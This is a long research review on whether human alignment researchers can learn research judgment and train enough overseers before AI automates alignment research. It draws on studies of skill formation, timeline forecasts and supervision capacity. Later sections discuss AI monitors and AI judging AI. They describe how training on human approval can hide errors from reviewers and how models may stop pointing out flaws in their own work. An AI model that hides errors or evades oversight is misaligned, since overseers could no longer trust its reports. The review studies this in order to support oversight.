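The TASTE study doesn't estimate how long alignment researchers take to acquire judgment, because it doesn't compare novices with veterans. Its most experienced researchers had worked on AI safety for four years, and Baig and colleagues do not report whether they agreed with others more often than those with six months' experience did. The study also can't show whose preferences were right, since nobody in it carried out the proposals. Reviewers in older sciences agree with each other about as little, so the low agreement in the study needn't mean that alignment researchers are unusually bad at judging proposals.

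Testing whether verdicts are correct means comparing them with results, as Wen and colleagues did for other AI research. Their trained model was right 63.6% of the time on 35 unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have seen. Alignment researchers could run a similar test on their own unpublished projects, but only those whose success they can measure.

A little evidence about newcomers comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with alignment mentors. MATS gave 393 applicants a test in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors later put 47% of those who exceeded expectations on their lists of preferred applicants, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. Test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a combined score for research, technical and soft skills. This fits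 the idea that taste is separate from skill, but applicants with low skill scores had already been turned away, which would weaken any correlation. Mentors also seem to have seen the test results before choosing, so the results may have influenced their rankings.

### Judging arguments instead of experiments

Some alignment work is theoretical. A researcher may argue that a certain kind of training would make a future model deceptive, and nobody can yet run the experiment that would settle it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring judgment on such questions. It covers questions with no accessible answer and no agreed method for finding one, in fields including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rated how well a critique damages an argument instead of judging which conclusion is true.

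One example is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this critique near zero, because a statement about what somebody believes is still a factual statement. Another critic points out that calling all her beliefs true amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to. The same raters gave this critique almost full marks.

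To find out how much such ratings depend on the rater, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate each of 52 critiques. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing them, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, and only three stayed large. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

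This looks much better than the result in TASTE, but the two aren't directly comparable. These raters had about twice as long to discuss each item, and they converged with people from the same discussion, whereas Baig and colleagues measured agreement with outsiders. Much of the improvement may have come from raters rechecking their own ratings. Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, and rechecking most of them before any discussion reduced this to 0.077. She could see AI models' ratings while she rechecked, though she felt they helped little. A theorist can apparently correct many of her own mistakes by returning to an argument later, without waiting for an experiment or a mentor.

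If all the raters overlook the same assumption, however, no result will come along to correct them.

### Why feedback is poor in alignment research

Alignment is a young field with few settled results, so a newcomer can't practise on old projects whose value everyone now accepts. Even well-regarded lines of work can lose support quickly. Many interpretability researchers took up sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an update in which Nanda's team reported negative results for the tool on practical tasks and gave it lower priority. A student who copied an expert's enthusiasm for the tool in 2023 would have waited until 2025 for this correction. Later that year, Nanda still told beginners to learn how to use the tool, so even the correction wasn't final.

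The larger problem is that researchers can't yet observe what they most want to know. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts alignment with research that makes AI models more capable. A researcher who wants a model to write better programs can train it, measure its score, change the training and try again. But alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful future model will behave well when it could cause serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about what the powerful model would do.

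Suppose Lena's method stops a small chatbot from flattering its users. She learns within a day that it worked on that chatbot, but not whether it would keep a much more capable system from telling its developers what they want to hear about its own safety. She could run a hundred such experiments and get very good at predicting their results without finding out whether those results predict how the more capable system would behave.

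Other sciences have worked with wrong ideas for decades and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because a company that wrongly judges a model safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake. Their argument is about future systems. A mistake about a weak model may do little harm, but it would also teach researchers less about dangerous systems than the mistakes that are too harmful to risk.

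Researchers also get little practice at combining evidence. Suppose three safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if half of each test's failures happen because the model recognises that it is being tested, and a model that recognises one test also recognises the other two, all three will miss it at least 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. A researcher could interpret each test correctly and still be far too confident that the model is safe, and she would not have learned about this problem from her earlier experiments.

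### Where alignment feedback is fast

Some alignment research does not have this problem, because there are standard tests for several faults of current models, including flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety rules). A researcher working on these faults can quickly find out whether a fix improves the score.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used such tests to check experienced researchers' ideas. They recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to propose a training method but could not try it. Chen and colleagues then ran the 30 proposals, which covered seven faults. For three of the seven, no proposal improved the model on every test without making it significantly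 less capable. Even researchers who knew the subject evidently found it hard to make good first guesses.

AI agents working on the same faults overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. They had a large advantage, because they could see each score and try again, and the reported result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. People might have done much better with as many tries. A second comparison casts more doubt on the value of experience. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human proposals and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. The agents could abandon a human idea after trying it, which limited the harm from bad ideas, but the good ones gave no visible head start.

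Quick tests like these could also train people. Each method took about half an hour to train on one processor, so Lena could predict the scores of ten methods in the morning and check her predictions the next day. In three weeks she would have about as many results as the agents did. She would learn which training methods raise a score, and could check some of her other guesses, such as whether the improvement carries over to a test she held back or to a larger model. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against only one test did not carry over well. A beginner could discover this herself in a few days, but the researchers who proposed a single idea and never saw it run could not learn it from that work.

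## Do people still learn to judge when AI does the work?

When Lena runs her own experiments, she gets some practice at judging them. If a training run gives an odd score, she has to find out why, and next time she knows what to look for. If an AI agent writes the code, fixes the errors and sends her a finished report, she saves weeks of work but misses that practice. If all newcomers work this way, laboratories could run short of people who can tell when such a report is wrong.

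On the other hand, she would see far more results. Suppose she needs two weeks to carry out an experiment herself, or half a day to order one from an AI agent and study the outcome. In a 50-week year she could do 25 of her own or study 500 of the agent's. She would learn more in total from the agent's experiments if she learned more than a twentieth as much from each as from one of her own. But she may not learn the same things. She could learn from 500 reports how often a promising pilot holds up, yet not learn to suspect a bug that no report mentions.

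The effect probably also depends on what a person can already do. Experienced researchers might lose skills they stop using, while beginners might never form them, or might form a different skill, such as directing AI agents and checking their work. Nearly all the controlled evidence is about whether people learn an ordinary skill when AI helps them with it.

### Programmers learning a new library

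In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could produce complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

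The programmers with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The effect size was 0.74, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, although four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time and none of those with it did.

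The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is probably the part of the quiz closest to an overseer's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors to fix, typically three compared with one. Programmers with seven or more years of coding experience also scored lower if they had the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

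| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
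| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who had no AI, even if the assistant wrote their code. Typing the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. This suggests that people can let an AI write their code and still learn, if they work out why the code is right. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those curious enough to ask how the code works might have learned more under any conditions.

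The study lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show what happens over months. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which need even less from the user than a chat assistant does. A ban on AI may also be hard to enforce. In one of their pilot studies, about a quarter of the participants used AI despite being explicitly warned not to.

### Better practice, worse tests

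*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment in mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

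KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test taken without AI. Students with a hint-giving version solved 127% more but did no better on the test. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have misjudged who was learning. A mentor could make the same mistake about a trainee who hands in excellent AI-assisted reports.

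The size of the loss varies between studies, partly because of their design. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then three more to solve alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12. This removed more of the weak participants from the group without AI, because weak participants with AI could ask it for the answers.

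Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone before they got any help. Among the 585 people they kept, the gap shrank: those who had used the AI scored 71% and those who hadn't scored 77%, an effect size of 0.20. AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. Here too, people chose how to use the AI. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some may have learned just as much but stopped trying once the AI was taken away.

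Other tasks show a similar pattern. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. They used the AI more when it cost them less, and those who had used it did worse at the end. Stefanos Poulidis, Osbert Bastani and a colleague studied longer-term learning among members of chess clubs. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players who could get AI help whenever they wanted learned less and practised less. It attributes the harm to help with problems hard enough to teach the player something, and describes help with other problems as low-risk.

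None of these experiments tested research judgment. A learner who practises fractions or chess alone soon finds out whether she was right. A researcher who works alone for a year may not find out, so she might lose less by handing the work to AI. Researchers might lose more by handing over debugging, because it gives them fast feedback and they need the skill to notice when a result is wrong.

### Learning from finished work

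The best evidence that people can still learn when AI does the work comes from writing. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters for job applications with or without an AI tool. Those with the tool improved more, despite spending less time and effort. In a second experiment, people who practised with the tool again improved more than those who practised alone, but people who only saw an AI-written letter they couldn't edit did just as well as those who practised with the tool.

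Seeing one good example apparently helped more than practising without one, which supports the idea that Lena could learn from experiments she didn't carry out. However, a reader can see most of what makes a cover letter good, whereas a research report may leave out the most serious faults in the research. Lena could therefore learn from finished reports what a well-designed experiment looks like, but perhaps not how to find the faults in one that only looks well designed.

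Lena would also have to do something with the results, because feedback alone taught people little in the laboratory studies of judgment and the forecasting tournament. If she lets the agent choose each experiment and explain the outcome, she can read 500 reports without finding out whether her own guesses were right.

### Doctors who worked without AI again

Evidence that experts lose skills by relying on AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

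In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They measured how often the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in examinations done without AI. The rate was 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

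The study had no comparison group, so a change in season or in the patients could explain part of the decline. For example, if doctors had started using AI for the patients most likely to have growths, they would have found fewer in the remaining patients without losing any skill. The decline persisted after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

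| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier examinations) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards. Three of the experienced doctors improved and three declined, as one might expect from chance. But the results are still consistent with a fall in the experienced doctors' true rate from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as bad as the Polish result.

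The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less around the screen when AI was marking growths. A habit like that could carry over to the next patient and then wear off. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI didn't decline after they began using it.

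The inexperienced doctors' results help test whether AI could speed up learning. The AI marked growths on the screen as they worked, including some they would have missed, so they got faster feedback than trainees usually do. The group found growths more often after the AI was removed than at the start, but almost all of that improvement disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three doctors who had found growths least often at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Because some doctors did so few examinations, a lasting benefit is still possible.

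### How AI changes scientists' work

Scientists are already spending their time differently. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. Those who saved time with it saved just under seven hours a week on average (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026) and put most of that time back into research.

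AI seems to have made hypotheses easier to generate than to test. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

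Someone who saves seven hours a week by using AI and spends a quarter of that time checking its work will do 84 hours of checking in a 48-week year. This could be useful practice for overseeing AI, but its value depends on the feedback. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that checking usually means reading code or a proof in computer science and mathematics, and running laboratory tests in the life sciences. A biologist who tests a prediction finds out whether it was right, but a programmer who reads and approves an AI system's code may never learn about an error she missed.

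Scientists use AI for more than routine work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When the scientists were exploring new directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate. They asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. They didn't necessarily accept the other answers blindly, because they may have checked them elsewhere.

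About half of the scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas. A student who picks projects from an AI system's list gets some practice at comparing ideas, but less at thinking of one that isn't on the list. Neither study tested whether scientists' judgment got better or worse.

### Could beginners learn a different skill?

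The best-supported finding is that beginners learn less of an ordinary skill when AI does the task for them. This comes from randomised trials in several subjects, but most lasted about an hour and none involved research. The evidence that experts lose skills from using AI is weaker and inconsistent. Whether beginners can learn to oversee AI without first learning to do the work is largely untested, because the trials took the AI away before testing participants. An overseer will usually have AI available and must notice when it is wrong.

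AI tools may affect strong and weak learners differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a practice pattern that the study treats as a sign of AI use was associated with slower improvement, but this was not the case for users linked to teams at two elite international contests. The study suggests that contests without AI select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. Strong programmers may also know enough to learn from AI-written code, which would fit MATS's interviews about how senior engineers use AI tools better.

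*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of how people use AI at work show them using skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because controlled studies are too small to show that.

A direct test would compare two ways of training overseers. For three months, half the trainees would carry out a few projects themselves, and the other half would direct AI agents through many more, writing down a prediction before each result. Everyone would then use AI to review the same set of new reports, some sound and some with hidden errors. The trial would need about 29 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found among programmers, and about 392 per group for a difference as small as the one in Liu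 and colleagues' second experiment.

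## Is there time to train overseers before alignment research is automated?

If several laboratories started such a trial in January 2027, they would have results by about the summer. Some forecasters expect AI systems to be able to replace the best human researchers before the end of 2027. Most research training takes longer than the time left before then, so people who start now could finish too late. How much that matters depends partly on what overseers will have to judge.

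### What overseers would do

Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton set out four levels of automation in *Automation collapse*, an essay on using AI to develop methods for making AI systems safe.

| What AI does | What people have to judge |
|---|---|
| Fills in the details of a method that people wrote | Whether mistakes in the details could make the method unsafe |
| Writes the method, which people test | Whether the tests would expose an unsafe system |
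| Writes the method and explains it, and people check the reasoning as well as the tests | Whether the new methods, experiments and arguments are sound |
| Decides for itself when its results are right | Whether it deserves that much trust |

Suppose Lena designs a way to train chatbots not to flatter people and has an AI label 10,000 answers. Some labels will be wrong, and she has to judge whether the errors could spoil the method. The Transformer magazine article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts several existing uses of AI at this level of automation, including models used to detect misbehaviour in other models.

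If the AI system invents the training method itself, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' study did, Lena could ignore how the method works and just check that the chatbot now flatters users on only 2 of 100 questions. But Irving and colleagues argue that she can rely on this score only if she has good reason to think an unsafe chatbot would have failed the test. They think finding such a reason is much like showing that a method written by people is safe, and needs the same scrutiny.

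Lena could also read the AI system's reasoning. She would then depend less on the tests, but she might have to follow an argument that nobody has made before. Irving and colleagues advise laboratories to decide in advance what evidence they will accept and who will check it.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how the work might change. At first, people choose the research directions and decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. Later, AI systems propose the directions and assemble the evidence, while people act more like a funding agency that assesses the results of its grants. Overseers would then spend less time interpreting single experiments and more on broad choices, which are harder to learn to make.

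### Why mistakes may survive review

Overseers may have to catch a mistake at the first attempt, because a company could release a dangerous model before later research exposes the error. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems' errors to be harder to spot than people's.

One reason is that developers train AI systems on human approval. Suppose an AI system's reports contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes exactly those 80, the reports are much better, but reviewers will catch none of the remaining 20.

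AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that tests whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. Hands-on experience may help less with such errors. A researcher who was once misled by a noncommittal chatbot will look out for the next one, but she has no such experience with mistakes that human researchers don't make.

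Another problem is that AI systems can write far more papers than people can read carefully. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The papers are also more likely to share a weakness if the same AI system wrote them all.

Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training human judges carefully would help but probably wouldn't be enough. They want researchers to find ways to split hard judgments into easier ones, although experts may still disagree about some of the pieces. In one of their proposed experiments, one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This experiment could also serve as a course for overseers.

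### How long training takes

Alignment fellowships usually last three or four months. New researchers then tend to work for a few years before leading their own projects, and many do a doctorate, which takes three to six years. The Digital Tutor turned Navy recruits into capable technicians in 16 weeks, but nobody has built anything like it for research.

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs one of the fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Many said they had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many people well, so even organisations with money to spend hire mainly people who need little help. This makes it harder for newcomers to get the experience employers want.

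Interviewees also said that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. MATS Research calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

AI tools had made experience more valuable to these employers. Senior engineers noticed when AI-written code was badly designed and told the AI how to fix it, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people who could set a direction and check what AI produces.

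These are impressions from a small number of interviews, and MATS Research didn't measure anyone's judgment. Employers may also notice a junior engineer's bad code more easily than a senior engineer's bad choice of project.

Some employers wanted shorter trials rather than longer fellowships. A four-week trial would let them screen four to five times as many candidates, though the candidates would finish less research. Even a short programme can test some skills well. A fellow who made five predictions a week about small experiments could verify a hit rate of about 65% in 16 weeks, though she couldn't verify her skill at choosing problems in that time.

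### When could AI replace researchers?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecaster had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

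Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to 2^0.8.

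They then extended several trends, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their more detailed model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the scenarios that matched this speed-up, and a later date when the scenarios also had to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

Much of this evidence comes from one company, so the methods may agree partly because they share errors. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

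Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Leading a task roughly means doing most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. The 26% therefore depends on Claude's assessment of its own contribution. The figure also covers AI development in general, and alignment research may be easier or harder to automate.

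Other forecasts are less extreme. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to that by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

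Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have reacted too strongly to METR's findings on the automation of AI research. He points out that a system could be superhuman at AI research and still lack the data to match experts in other fields, but overseers of AI research would already have a problem at that point. His other objection matters more for these overseers. If Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments, AI systems may have contributed less than METR's estimate suggests.

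Forecasters' track record is a reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The latest forecasts could still be wrong, because people who recently underestimated progress may overcorrect.

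Forecast dates can also move a long way in a few months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the previous forecast. A single date is therefore a poor basis for planning a three-year training programme.

### What AI still judges poorly

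In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does itself. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

The models' failures were largely errors of judgment. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in a system that reviews AI-written research.

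The models may not stay this weak for long. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against Epoch's standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published less than a month before these results, reported the previous round, in which the best models averaged 65%. The two rounds may not be exactly comparable.

AI does better at choosing the next step in a project already under way. In a test reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best model's choice of next step beat the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news. Jaffe and Sherburn found AI similarly strong on tasks with clear scores. So an overseer who is good only at choosing the next experiment may soon add little, while one who can tell which findings matter could be useful for longer.

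### Counting back from the forecasts

Lead time is the time between starting to train a person and being able to rely on their judgment. Subtracting it from a forecast date gives the latest month in which training could start.

The table uses February 2027, from Lifland and colleagues' model, and December 2027, by which they think AI will probably have replaced researchers. December 2028 approximates Sentinel's forecast, and December 2030 approximates Patel's. Sentinel and Patel forecast superhuman AI in general, which may arrive later than AI that can replace researchers.

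| Forecast date | Latest start, four-month fellowship | Latest start, three years of research work | Latest start, six-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | October 2026 | February 2024 | February 2021 |
| December 2027 | August 2027 | December 2024 | December 2021 |
| December 2028 | August 2028 | December 2025 | December 2022 |
| December 2030 | August 2030 | December 2027 | December 2024 |

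A six-year doctorate started now would finish too late for any of these dates. Three years of research work would finish in time only for the 2030 date. A fellowship would finish in time for every date except the earliest, but the MATS interviews suggest that few people are ready to judge research independently after four months.

People who have already started doing research need less time. A doctoral student who began in 2023 could finish by 2029, and someone with two years of research experience could have three years by the end of 2027. A course for these people would probably produce overseers sooner than one for beginners.

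Laboratories need overseers before the forecast dates, since Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. They may also need them afterwards, because a company whose AI researchers outperform its staff could still want people to decide whether to release a model. The dates therefore aren't strict deadlines for training overseers, but someone who finishes training in 2030 may have to judge research quite unlike anything she practised on.

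### How fast the number of supervisors can grow

Senior researchers have to train their own successors, which limits how fast a field can grow. Suppose it has 100 supervisors with two trainees each, and half the trainees become supervisors after three years. If nobody leaves, the number of supervisors is then

100 × (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 200

The figures are only illustrative, but the starting number is plausible. Transformer reports that the number of full-time researchers working on catastrophic risks from AI grew from about 100 when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 to about 600 by 2025.

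Taking on more trainees would speed this up somewhat. If each supervisor took four and the same share succeeded, there would be 300 supervisors after three years. Shortening the training would help much more. If it took one year instead of three, 100 supervisors would become 200 after one year, 400 after two and 800 after three.

Even doubling the number of supervisors to 200 might not be enough. If the amount of research AI systems produce doubles every year, it will be eight times as large after three years, and each supervisor will have four times as much to oversee.

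Training also takes time that supervisors could spend on research or oversight. If each trainee takes a tenth of a supervisor's time, 200 trainees take as much time as 20 full-time supervisors. Over three years, that is 60 years of work, which the 100 new supervisors could make up in about seven months. But if AI replaces researchers after two years, the field will have spent 40 years of its supervisors' time and gained no new supervisors. The trainees would have done some research in the meantime, which would offset part of the loss.

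### Newcomers or experienced researchers?

The best argument for training newcomers now is that nobody knows when research will be automated. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it assumes that everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. If AI research isn't automated until the 2030s, a field that stopped training people in 2026 would badly need the people it didn't train.

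*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) favors concentrating on people who already have good judgment. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all clearly specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. Over the next 18 months, to about September 2027, he did not expect AI to replace human judgment in turning vague worries into precise questions or deciding which research directions matter.

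For example, researchers worry that a model might only pretend to share their aims. Before they can test for this, somebody has to define it precisely enough to be sure the test measures the right thing. AI could suggest 20 definitions, but Africa thinks a person would still have to pick the one that captures the original worry.

This kind of judgment also becomes more valuable when researchers can run more experiments. If AI lets Lena run 50 experiments a month instead of two, good taste can improve 50 choices instead of two. Africa therefore recommends that funders stop paying mainly for people to carry out experiments and spend heavily on senior researchers with good taste and on tools for them, though he has low confidence in his advice to hire many such people.

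It is hard to tell who has good taste. The alignment researchers in *TASTE* agreed with one another about as often as they would have by chance, and seniority was a poor guide to accuracy in most studies of scientific judgment. Funders who choose people by reputation may therefore give more resources to researchers who are confident rather than right. Africa himself describes the numerical evidence on AI's ability to formalise problems as thin.

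Funders could reduce this risk by testing experienced researchers on unpublished results before giving them more responsibility. They could also ask each researcher to take one trainee instead of two. In the example above, the field would then have 150 supervisors after three years instead of 200, but each supervisor would spend half as much time on training.

### Letting AI judge AI

Some researchers think people will have to leave much of the judging to AI. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in a talk on automating alignment that solving alignment may take a lot of work in a short time, and that human researchers are few and slow. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it better than they would. Transformer reports that he considers this much easier than aligning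 a superhuman system directly.

AI already does most of the routine monitoring at Anthropic. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week for closer inspection, and about 50 reach a person. The monitors check what agents do rather than whether their research is sound, but these figures show how little of the material people might see.

AI reviewers can find problems that other AI systems leave out of their reports. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found that it sometimes failed to mention a glaring problem but identified it immediately when they asked. An overseer without years of experience could benefit from this by routinely asking what is wrong with a result. However, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer that training can discourage models from pointing out flaws in their own work.

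A second model may miss the same errors as the first, especially if both come from the same company and learned from similar data. Transformer asked alignment researchers how they would decide whether a model was ready to do safety research independently, and found no agreed test or standard. Until there is one, somebody has to decide how far to trust the AI reviewers.

AI reviewers may also become good enough too late. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies having a reason to improve evaluation, since poor evaluation also slows the automation of other sciences. But he warns that they might solve the problem only after AI development has sped up so much that little time remains for alignment research.

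### Slowing automation

If overseers can't be ready in time, companies could automate more slowly. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI system that can replace their researchers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause, until alignment and security are much better.

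The main objection is practical. Transformer compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer everyone to slow down but doesn't want to do so alone. A company that pauses alone also can't stop its competitors from building the systems it is worried about.

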